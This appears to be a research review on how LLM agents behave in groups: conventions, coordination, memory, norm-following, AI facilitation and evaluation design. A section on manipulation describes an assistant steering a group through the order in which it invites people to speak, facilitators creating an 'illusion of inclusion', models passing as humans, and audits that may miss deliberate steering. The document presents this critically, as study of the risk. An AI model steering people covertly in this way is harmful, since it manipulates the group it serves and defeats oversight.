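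If a company used such a simulation to test whether hiding names makes elections fairer, its conclusion would depend on which model it used. Among people, hiding names lowered the share of male leaders by ten percentage points, though with this many groups the drop could be chance. In the simulations, the share fell slightly with Gemini but rose by nine points with GPT and by 16 with Claude.

The agents voted after reading the transcript of the human group's chat rather than talking to one another, because the conversations that models produced in early trials went in directions that human ones didn't. The study therefore tests how agents judge a human discussion, not whether they could have a similar one themselves. It also used small models from April 2025, and larger ones may match people better.

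### Long games and guessing games

*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* studies agents that do talk to one another, using the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. It analysed 985 human games, then had agents play seven of them with the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. By measures calculated from the text, the agents' games were less creative and more cohesive than the human games, and giving the agents simple personas did not make their games match the human ones. The result is preliminary because only seven games were simulated, but it is consistent with the overly agreeable discussions in Shao's study.

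Agents can also coordinate too little. In Group Binary Search, players have 15 rounds to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Each player picks a number in secret, and after each round everyone gets the same feedback, which gives either only the direction of the error ("too high") or its size as well ("too high by 15"). The players have to divide the correction among themselves without discussing it. If three players' total is 15 too high and each subtracts 15, the new total is 30 too low.

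*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared human groups of two to 17 with groups of agents running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models from 2024 and 2025. When groups were told the size of their error, the human groups corrected about 77% of it per round on average, and the agent groups about 139%. Starting from an error of 20, the human groups would reduce it to about 5, while the agent groups would overshoot by about 8.

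People also learned to keep their number unchanged. In groups of ten or more, 19% of them did so throughout a game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No agent did this. Human groups needed fewer rounds as they played more games, while most agent groups hardly improved.

In groups of two or three that heard only "too high" or "too low", agents that reasoned step by step did better than people, needing between 6.7 and 8.1 rounds compared with 9.3. But when the feedback included the size of the error, people needed only 4.3 rounds, while these agents needed between 5.0 and 10.3.

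### Conventions that no agent preferred

Agents will increasingly deal with one another, and then their behaviour as a group matters whether or not it resembles people's. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, looked for behaviour that a test of a single agent would miss. They used the naming game, in which a population can settle on a shared word for something without anyone organising it:

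1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters in random order, with a record of its last five meetings.
3. Each picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. Each agent finds out what the other chose and adds it to its memory. The program then picks another pair.

The agents weren't told about a population and were rewarded only for agreeing within their pair, but every population still came to use a single letter. Three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Human groups formed conventions in the same way in earlier laboratory experiments.

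All ten letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference among them on the first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues call such a skew in the population's choices a *collective bias*.

They traced how it arises in a version with only two letters, Q and M, and agents running on Llama 3.1. An agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to even to be chance. After one meeting, an agent nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it hadn't. Averaged over the possible first meetings, the probability of picking M was still about even, at 48.7%. After two meetings, it was 56.3%.

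The lean toward M appears because the model responds differently to mirror-image histories. Suppose an agent plays M with a partner who plays Q, then switches to Q and meets a partner who plays M. After these two failures, it returns to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent returns to its first choice, Q, only 45.1% of the time. Each time a meeting settles on M, M becomes more common in other agents' memories, until the whole population uses it.

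The bias is absent from an agent that hasn't met anyone yet, but it can appear in a single agent with a history of interactions. Similarly, in Granovetter's crowds, asking people what they would do alone reveals nothing about how they respond to the first rioter. A tester could have found the bias without running a population by giving one agent a range of invented histories.

The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter. Theoretical models and human experiments had suggested that a committed minority of around 25% can overturn a convention, though estimates vary widely. Among the agents, the required share ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

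### How the size of the group changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to populations too large to run directly. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated agents by drawing words from these probabilities. Where they also ran the models, the simulations closely matched the results.

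One study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his". A single GPT-4o agent had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but populations of GPT-4o agents increasingly did.

| GPT-4o agents in the population | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

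In a small population, a few chance matches early on can make either word win. In a large one, these chance effects average out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories determines which word wins. A developer testing ten agents would see "White" win more than a quarter of the time, but with a thousand agents it would never win.

For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, then

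$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term accounts for agents that leave memory $k$ when they have a new meeting. The second adds up the meetings that create memory $k$. Agents with memories $i$ and $j$ meet at a rate proportional to $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the meeting leaves the first agent with memory $k$. The population stops changing when the two terms balance, as they do when everyone uses the same word. For many pairs of words, consensus on one word is stable, but a small disturbance is enough to break consensus on the other. For other pairs, consensus on either word is stable, but a large population that starts without memories always settles on the same word.

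The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse a preference, as when a single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay" but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Individual agents had nearly identical tendencies on "her" and "his" across models, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

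These are choices between words in a game with no context, so they don't show that a thousand GPT-4o agents would treat people differently. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. The bias still appeared and grew with population size, but they haven't established whether reversals also occur in that version. They didn't run the same word pairs with people, so it is unclear whether human groups would show anything similar.

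### Prompts, memorised games and copies

Such results may not reflect any new group behaviour. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that models may have learned about these games in training and be reproducing the known result. When they showed a model the naming-game prompt and asked about the game, the model identified it as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence. They also objected that consensus is trivial when agents keep whichever word last matched.

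This account of the critique comes from the response to it by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They also asked several models whether the game involved one other player or a whole population, and every response said one other player. They argue that a model that expects a single partner can't be acting out what it has read about populations. If pairs of agents stuck with their first successful word, different pairs would stick with different words and the population would stay divided.

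The agents in the two-letter game reached consensus, so they must have been using more of their history than the strategy the model recommended, which was to keep a letter after a match and switch after a mismatch. If every agent followed that strategy, a Q agent and an M agent that met would both switch, leaving the same number of each in the population. The population could then have consensus only if it started with it.

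Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that agents who knew the game should protect an established convention, yet small minorities overturned some conventions. And an agent can't predict which letter will win just from knowing that such games converge. These are good arguments against the claim that training data explains the collective bias, but they are less decisive about convergence itself, because asking a model about a game doesn't show what determined its moves. The researchers concede that contamination could ruin other experiments. In their informal trials with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other accepts or refuses, most models cited the published literature as the basis for their choices.

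The Prisoner's Dilemma is just as well known, and a model could recognise it from the payoffs even when the actions are named after colours. But the agents haven't played like the people in the published experiments, so memorised results can't fully explain their behaviour in this game either.

Prompts have a clearer effect. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that telling agents their neighbours "are humans" substantially changed the agents' behaviour, although saying that an agent was a student or giving its gender made little difference. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) used a game like Group Binary Search, and one of its preliminary prompts told every agent to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten agents that followed this exactly would all guess the same number, so their total would always be a multiple of ten and could never equal a target of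 57. An observer who hadn't read the prompt might mistake this failure for a fact about how models behave in groups.

The same thing could happen without such an instruction if the agents are all copies of one model and react alike. Maini and colleagues tested this by putting different models in the same group. The mixed groups switched numbers about as often as single-model groups. When told the size of the error, mixed groups of two or three agents needed 13.8 rounds on average, more than groups of any single model, and no larger mixed group finished within 15. So using copies of one model doesn't explain why agents coordinate badly in this game. Changing the prompt or the degree of randomness also made little difference, but fine-tuning a Qwen model with rewards for sensibly keeping its number made it do so more often.

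Conventions may depend more on copying. Flint and colleagues tested only populations in which every agent ran on the same model, and left mixed populations to later work. If half the agents ran on Qwen and half on Llama, one half would lean towards "her" and the other towards "his", and results from the separate populations don't show which word the mixed population would adopt.

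## How does a model turn its reading of people into useful behaviour?

An assistant that takes part in the real launch meeting has to act on what it infers, unlike a forecaster who simulates the meeting and only has to get the result right. The assistant can infer correctly but still act badly.

### Four choices in one chat

Suppose the four colleagues move their discussion to a group chat that includes the assistant. The accountant writes that the launch must happen in March because the marketing budget expires at the end of that month. The engineer doesn't reply, but the day before she told the assistant privately that testing will run into April. The lead then writes that everyone seems to agree and asks the assistant to draft the announcement.

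The assistant has to choose whether to say anything beyond the draft, whom to say it to, whose private information to use, and whose interests to serve. These choices affect one another. If it warns the whole group that testing is behind schedule, it exposes the engineer as the source, since nobody else could have told it. If it writes to her alone, it uses only what she told it, but the lead may announce the date before she answers.

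Telling the assistant to serve the group as a whole does little to determine what it should do. Suppose each person would rate three plans from 0 to 10, and the third plan is to give the product to a few customers in March and to everyone else in April.

| | March | April | Limited release in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Designer | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Accountant | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Engineer | 1 | 9 | 6 |
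| Total | 26 | 20 | 25 |

An assistant that maximises total satisfaction would support March. One that prioritises whoever is worst off would support the limited release, because nobody rates it below 6. One that follows whoever instructs it would write the March announcement for the lead, but would have argued for April if the engineer had asked first.

But the lead's 10 probably depends on the product working. If it fell to 3 after the lead heard about the tests, the total for March would drop to 19, below both alternatives. So bringing the engineer's information into the discussion matters more here than the formula for a compromise. The assistant could ask her privately whether she wants to raise the problem herself, and tell the lead that it will finish the draft once everyone has confirmed the date. If she would rather not speak up, the assistant should respect that, even though the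 group may make a worse decision.

### Predicting people and adapting to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others think or will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They tested models in simple matrix games, in which a table gives the payoff for each combination of moves, against partners with very simple habits. Some models predicted their partners' behaviour well but adapted to it badly, and the reverse also happened.

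A model's actions don't always match its predictions. If a partner in rock-paper-scissors plays rock every time, one model may correctly predict rock but play scissors, and lose. Another may learn that paper keeps winning and play it, yet give the wrong answer when asked what the partner will do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". The mouldy Pringles example is similar, but there models failed to predict Mary's action, whereas here the model's own action doesn't fit its prediction.

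Riemer and colleagues conclude that most existing tests measure the wrong ability. That conclusion holds for an assistant whose job is to act, though a partner who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is very different from four colleagues who respond to what the assistant does. More recent tests use group conversations, and each covers one skill the assistant in the chat would need.

### Remembering who said what

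Many memory systems for chatbots assume a single user. They condense the conversation into short facts and often replace an old fact when a new statement conflicts with it. This works when one person changes her mind, but if the accountant asks for March and the engineer later asks for April, it can delete the accountant's request.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight memory and search systems on long workplace chats set in four industries. GPT-5 wrote the messages from a plan that specified who replies to whom and included disagreements and reversed decisions. Each question comes from a particular member of the group, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" means a piece of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design computer systems.

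The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25, an old formula that ranks messages by the words they share with the question, scored 43.2% and beat the other four systems built as memories for agents.

| Type of question | Hindsight | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several messages | 42.3% | 40.1% |
| Keeping up with changed decisions | 17.8% | 25.2% |
| Terms that different people use differently | 37.7% | 14.2% |
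| Questions about "me" or "my" | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Dates and the order of events | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Recognising that the chat has no answer | 77.1% | 78.0% |

The best system got 27.1% of the questions about changed decisions right. Systems usually failed because they didn't find the relevant message, which happened on 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system and the industry. Much less often, they had the message and still answered wrongly (7% to 24%). Yang and colleagues attribute the missed messages to the condensing step, which discards the speaker and the thread before the answering model receives anything. On questions about differences in vocabulary, however, models often misread the relevant messages even when they had them.

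The scores are lower than ordinary use would produce, since the researchers kept only questions that a search-based assistant had failed to answer. If anything, that selection should have hurt BM25 more than the others. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, built the memories, and a stronger model might preserve more. Even so, an assistant with memories like these could easily attribute the accountant's deadline to the whole team.

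### Picking up a group's unwritten rules

The assistant also has to fit its manner to the group. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests eight models on 38 invented group chats in which the other members follow an unstated rule. In some groups, people respond to bad news with a practical next step and never with sympathy. In others, they answer yes-or-no questions with a bare "yes" or "no". The model sees two or three examples of the rule among about 25 ordinary messages, then writes the next message. The table shows how often at least two of three attempts followed the rule, first with no special instruction and then with a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

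| Model | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

The typical failure is generic politeness, such as comforting somebody in a group whose members don't comfort each other. For the top two models, the hint never made a correct reply wrong, so they could evidently infer the rules but didn't use them unprompted, which is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Such a hint is only one sentence long, but it made Mistral's model worse, so a developer has to test it on the model they plan to use.

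With only 38 chats, the margins of error are wide (71% to 95% for Gemini's best score). The researchers also discarded any chat in which a Gemini model followed the rule without having seen the examples, which partly explains the low scores without a hint. Another Gemini model graded the replies. It agreed with a human on 85 of 100 and was stricter, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

Following a group's rules does not always help the group. The lead's team may have an unwritten rule against contradicting the lead in front of others. An assistant that scored 100% on such a test would also learn this rule and not mention the tests.

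### Helping one person without upsetting the rest

Suppose the engineer does speak up, and the accountant accuses her of having known for weeks. The assistant's goal is now to calm the engineer without making the accountant feel blamed. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) introduces a test of this called SocialMindChange. Four characters go through five connected scenes, and one of them tries to move another towards a better state of mind while keeping the group together. The model answers multiple-choice questions about what the helper should say next, how and why each person will change as a result, and which plan for all five scenes would work.

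GPT-4o had the best overall score of the models, 48.9%, compared with 76.6% for five graduate students. It chose the right next remark 62% to 77% of the time, depending on whether the question concerned beliefs, emotions, intentions or actions. It correctly predicted how that remark would change people only 33% to 41% of the time, while the students stayed above 75%. Its overall score also fell as the group grew, to 45.3% with five people and 37.5% with six.

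Liang and Nakamura report that the nine models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 54.2 percentage points below the students, but this figure is weak evidence about the models' social skill. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, and random guessing would beat that unless every question had more than 20 options, so it probably often failed to answer in the required format. No single weighting of the separate scores produces the overall scores, so the separate scores are the better guide. The correct answers come from a plot that a language model wrote and people checked, so they describe how characters were meant to react.

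If later models have the same weakness, an assistant should prefer remarks whose effects it can see and correct. For example, asking the accountant a short question is safer than following a five-step plan to influence her mood.

### Drafting what the group can accept

A system can also leave the conversation alone and look for a position that everyone could support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published an early and influential example in *Science*. Their Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works in rounds:

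1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts, ranks and selects again.

Suppose the accountant, the engineer and the designer use it to choose between the three launch plans, and it predicts these rankings:

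| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | March | Limited release | April |
| Engineer | April | Limited release | March |
| Designer | Limited release | March | April |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie, but comparing the plans in pairs produces a winner. The limited release beats March two to one, because the engineer and the designer prefer it, and it beats April two to one, because the accountant and the designer prefer it. With other rankings, the majorities can form a cycle in which each plan loses to another, just as the three judges' majorities contradicted one another. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which resolves most such cycles by comparing the sizes of the majorities.

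The result depends on how accurately the system models each person. If it wrongly predicts that the designer would put March first and the limited release second, March beats both alternatives by two to one. The criticism in step 5 gives the members a chance to correct the error, if the designer is willing to object.

The study's 5,734 participants discussed social and political questions. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at about 56% of comparisons. The human mediators were other participants with no special training, so the result doesn't show that the system would outdo a professional mediator. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after their members simply read one another's opinions. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly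 with a representative sample of the British public.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts these findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The criticism matters because the participants never talked to one another, and colleagues who have to work together after a decision may need to. Giving opinions privately does have an advantage, though, since nobody has to speak first. Wide support for a statement also doesn't make it a good decision, as when all four people in Harvey's story endorsed the trip to Abilene. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, observes that despite much speculation, there has been little empirical work on how well language models do such tasks.

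### A facilitator that chooses when to speak

The Habermas Machine works in fixed rounds, so it needs no method for choosing when to speak. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied a facilitator that can step into a live text chat at any time. Groups of three discussed a policy without having to agree, divided real money under rules that gave members unequal bargaining power, and tried to agree unanimously on a charity to receive a donation.

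In the first study, 144 groups had an AI facilitator that followed prompts written by the researchers, one for each task. The resulting 432 conversations became material for learning a single "playbook", a list of written rules that starts empty. The language model's weights never change. Learning repeats these steps:

1. One model reads some of the conversations, with the participants' ratings and the outcomes, and extracts lessons.
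2. Another adds, edits, merges or removes rules in the playbook.
3. At selected moments in other conversations, the facilitator chooses between speaking and silence, once with the new playbook and once with the previous one. It cites the rules behind each choice.
4. A judge model, which the researchers had adjusted to agree with human annotators, picks the better choice without knowing which playbook produced it.
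5. The cited rules gain or lose credit, and the system turns the failures into new lessons.

Many of the final playbook's 53 rules restrict when the facilitator speaks. It should stay silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, wait longer after a controversial claim, and not reopen an agreement the group has already reached. Under other rules, it should put one question to one person, invite quieter members to contribute, and work out what is still possible when someone leaves. On 736 moments from conversations outside the learning material, the judge preferred the playbook's choice to the original prompts' choice 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

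Liu and colleagues then used the playbook with 154 new groups.

| | Original prompts | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Productivity of the group (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Unanimous choice of charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Valid division of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |

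With the playbook, the facilitator spoke less and people reported less friction, but the groups didn't achieve more. Liu and colleagues conclude that the playbook preserved task outcomes because none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 150 groups in each study, that is weak evidence that outcomes didn't get worse. A rough 95% interval for the playbook's effect on the division of the money runs from 17 percentage points worse to one point better.

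The comparison also involves two studies with different participants, and those in the second expected less from an AI facilitator before they began. Neither study included groups without a facilitator, so the results can't show whether three people do better with one than on their own. Liu and colleagues note that in earlier live trials, facilitation by language models rarely improved consensus, although participants liked having it. Their method may also favour silence too much, because the judge evaluates one moment at a time and doesn't assess the effect of a facilitator staying quiet for ten minutes.

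### What products have done

Companies have put assistants into group chats without waiting for such evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that let up to 20 people share a conversation with the chatbot. OpenAI wrote that it had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide when to respond, and that anyone could summon it by name. To protect private information, ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in a group or form new memories there. In the launch chat, this design would have protected the engineer, but the assistant would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

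The announcement contains no measurements of how well ChatGPT judged when to speak. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that most users still preferred to talk to AI alone. OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining new group chats on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that the company did this to simplify the product and still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. The closure therefore doesn't show whether the social behaviour worked.

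Microsoft (2025) introduced Copilot Groups for up to 32 people. It focuses on tasks that require little understanding of what people think. It summarises threads, proposes options, counts votes and divides up work. Counting votes avoids the error in the minutes of the March meeting, as long as the engineer votes honestly.

In Microsoft Teams, Copilot can use everything the person asking has access to. If an answer draws on sources that some members of the chat can't open, the person who asked sees it first and can approve or reject sharing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents Claude Tag as a team member in the messaging program Slack that remembers information from the channels it has joined. ITPro's *Meet Claude Tag, Anthropic’s new AI teammate that works in Slack* reports that it doesn't learn from private channels, and that an optional "ambient" mode lets it raise matters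 without being asked, such as an unfinished task with no recent activity.

### Manipulation and exposure

Any knowledge of people that helps an assistant serve a group could also help it steer the group. Suppose again that the accountant objects unprompted, the engineer objects only after one other person has, and the designer only after two others have. If the assistant asks for their views in that order, it will get three objections. If it asks in the reverse order, it will get only one, from the accountant. In both cases the assistant says nothing false, and each person sees only a polite invitation to speak.

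Liu and colleagues report that the earlier facilitators quietly steered outcomes and created an "illusion of inclusion" without making participation more equal. People still liked them, so user satisfaction doesn't show that a facilitator is neutral. In both of Liu and colleagues' own studies, opinions shifted by 0.15 points on a five-point scale towards the policies under discussion, even though the facilitator was told to stay neutral, but discussion alone might have caused the shift. Winiarek and colleagues warn that a model that is good at picking up local norms could pass as a human member, deceive people more effectively, or join in when a group rewards harmful behaviour.

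Disclosure is the simplest safeguard, and Winiarek and colleagues recommend it, citing the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It stops an assistant from posing as a colleague but doesn't reveal why the assistant called on the designer first. Liu and colleagues told all participants about the facilitator in advance. They also propose auditing, since their playbook is readable and the facilitator cites the rules behind every decision. An auditor could find a rule that favours the lead. But a facilitator could cite "invite quieter members" for either order of speaking, so the auditor would also have to compare whom it invites, and when, across many meetings. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether an audit would catch deliberate steering.

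For private information, the strictest rule is to use only what everyone present may already see. If $K_i$ is the set of sources open to member $i$, an assistant in a group of $n$ people may then draw on

$$K_1 \cap K_2 \cap \dots \cap K_n.$$

The set can only shrink as people join. Microsoft's preview relaxes this rule by letting the person who asked share more. That protects against accidents, but the asker makes the decision rather than the person the information is about. A lead with access to the engineer's sick notes could approve an answer based on them. Any such rule also requires a memory that records where each fact came from, and the systems in *GroupMemBench* often lost that information.

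An assistant can even expose a secret without mentioning it. Suppose engineers confide doubts to it before 30% of launches. It asks the group about testing whenever one of them has done so, and in 20% of other cases. When the lead sees the question, the probability that the engineer has confided something rises from 30% to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\times 0.2} \approx 68\%.$$

If the assistant asks about testing before every launch, the question reveals nothing, and the engineer still gets an opening to answer it.

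## How should group-level behaviour be assessed?

Suppose a firm with many four-person product teams wants to know whether adding an assistant to their group chats would improve their decisions. Researchers have studied nearly the same question in two trials with people, and the results seem to conflict.

Two trials tested AI facilitation on hidden-profile tasks, like the choice of a student president. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Of the groups without a facilitator, 31% chose the best city, compared with 23% of those with an AI facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose a candidate for a faculty job. AI facilitation raised the share of groups that unanimously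 chose the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

The firm can't simply average these results, because the trials measured different things under different conditions. It needs its own trial, which it can build in five steps.

### Step 1: Decide what to measure

The firm could give each team an exercise with three possible launch dates and divide the facts among the members, so that one date is clearly best once they share all the facts. An assistant could then change four things.

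| What might change | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Members' answers | Share of members who privately choose the best date after the meeting |
| Distribution of answers | Spread of members' ratings of each date, before and after |
| Process | Shares of speaking time, and the share of facts known to only one member that come up |
| Group-level outcome | Whether the team chooses the best date |

The Gini coefficient is one way to measure how unequally people share the speaking time. If person $i$ in a team of $n$ speaks for a share $s_i$ of the time, it is

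$$G=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\sum_j |s_i-s_j|.$$

In a team of four, this measure of inequality in speaking time is 0 if everyone speaks equally and 0.75 if one person does all the talking. If the lead speaks for 70% of the time and the others for 10% each, it is 0.45.

An AI facilitator can improve a group's discussion without improving its decision, so a firm that measures only participation could wrongly judge the facilitator a success. In the city trial, groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts out of a possible 30, and the share of groups in which every member contributed a new fact rose from 39% to 61%. If the groups had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI facilitator would have chosen the best city, but only 23% did.

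Equal speaking time is an especially doubtful proxy for good decisions. Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups whose members speak about equally perform better across many tasks, but *High-performing teams* found no significant relationship.

Researchers also need to define the outcome carefully. In the hiring trial, a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a facilitator could raise the score by improving people's judgement or by getting them to agree. Córdova and colleagues tested one facilitator that messaged each member privately and another that messaged the whole group. The odds ratios they report for unanimous votes imply the following numbers of groups.

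| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among the unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator, compared with 70% and 68% in the two conditions with one. The main change was that far fewer groups ended up split, and how much this helped depends on what the split groups would have done next. If half of them had gone on to choose the best candidate by majority vote, the success rates would have been about 58% without a facilitator and 66% and 65% with one, a gain of about 8 percentage points instead of 24. A firm whose teams decide by majority should therefore measure the majority's choice.

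A single exercise isn't enough, however good the measure. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that Woolley and colleagues found a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, that explained 43% of the variation in groups' performance across tasks. More than half of the variation therefore came from other sources, such as the particular task. The firm should use several exercises and also follow some real decisions, even though nobody knows the best answer to them. For example, it could record whether launches were delayed.

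### Step 2: Choose the comparisons

The firm should assign teams to conditions at random, so that more enthusiastic teams aren't more likely to get the assistant. It also needs several comparisons, because each isolates a different effect. The invented numbers below show what the results might look like.

| Condition | Best date chosen |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| Nominal group without the assistant | 35% |
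| Interacting team without the assistant | 45% |
| Interacting team with the assistant | 55% |

A nominal group here is four people who work separately and whose most common answer counts as the group's. Its five-point advantage over one person comes from pooling answers. The interacting team gains another ten points because its members can influence one another, and the assistant adds ten more.

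Even that last gain may have little to do with the group, because the assistant might just help each person think. The firm can check by giving the assistant to people who work alone and combining their answers into nominal groups. If these groups choose the best date 40% of the time, the assistant adds five points without any interaction. It adds ten points in the interacting teams, so about half of its benefit there depends on members working together.

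*The Task Space* shows that whether teamwork appears to help can depend on the baseline. In its experiment, 1,231 people worked on some of 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six, at three levels of difficulty. The researchers formed nominal groups by randomly selecting people who had done the same task alone. Interacting groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of a nominal group in 93% of the conditions, but outperformed its best member in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual.

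The firm could also use its own team members for the solo condition by asking each for a private choice before the meeting, as Córdova and colleagues did. This controls for differences in ability, but people who have already chosen may defend their choice more stubbornly. If a random half of the teams skip the private choice, the firm can see whether asking for it affects the meeting. The exercise also has to work for both individuals and groups. For a study of teamwork, Weidmann and Deming looked for tasks that they could give to either with only minor changes.

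Comparing the assistant with a simpler alternative is also useful. Some groups in the city trial saw only a single message before they began, telling them that people might have different information and should share it. These groups mentioned 1.3 more facts than groups without the message, though this could be chance, while the AI facilitator's groups mentioned 2.9 more. A one-sentence message might therefore produce nearly half of the facilitator's apparent effect on sharing.

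### Step 3: Test whether the interaction adds anything

Assessing whole teams is expensive, so the firm should check whether it can predict teams' decisions just as well from tests of their members alone. The test below, which is not an established one, adapts the nominal-group method. That method compares how well groups perform, while this test compares how well two kinds of forecast predict what groups do.

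1. Test each member alone, recording what they know, which date they prefer and how confident they are.
2. Let the teams meet, and record the interaction up to a fixed point well before the decision.
3. Set some teams aside at random, making sure that nobody in them also belongs to one of the remaining teams.
4. Use the remaining teams to find the best additive prediction. It may weigh members differently or follow the most confident one, but it can use only what they did alone.
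5. Build a second predictor with the same information plus the record of the interaction, such as who spoke first and which facts came up.
6. Compare the two on the teams set aside.

If $y_g$ is 1 when team $g$ chooses March and 0 when it doesn't, and the two predictors give March probabilities of $a_g$ and $b_g$, then the average benefit of knowing about the interaction across $G$ unseen teams is

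$$\Delta=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[(y_g-a_g)^2-(y_g-b_g)^2\right].$$

Suppose two members of each team privately prefer March and two prefer April. If half of these teams choose March, the best additive prediction may be a 50% chance of March for every team, with an average squared error of 0.25. If teams adopt the first speaker's preference 80% of the time, a predictor that accounts for who spoke first can forecast 80% when that person prefers March and 20% when they prefer April. Its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so including the interaction reduces the error by 0.09.

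If $\Delta$ is close to zero and its margin of error is small, individual assessment is enough for that outcome. With only a few teams, the margin will be too wide to justify this conclusion. The conclusion also may not hold for other outcomes, since members' preferences might predict the date well but not whether the engineer speaks up.

The fixed point in step 2 of the procedure matters because a full transcript often gives away the decision. For example, a transcript that includes "OK, April it is" reveals that the team will choose April. Testing on unseen teams matters because a predictor with more information can always fit accidental patterns in the teams it has already seen. If the lead always speaks first, a predictor that gives extra weight to the lead's private preference may do just as well without any record of the meeting.

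Weidmann and Deming (2021) ran part of this test in *Team Players*. They assigned people at random to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual skills. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. These people scored higher on a test of social intelligence but didn't have higher IQs. Part of what an additive prediction misses may therefore be a trait that the firm could measure in individuals, as long as it tests more than their skill at the task.

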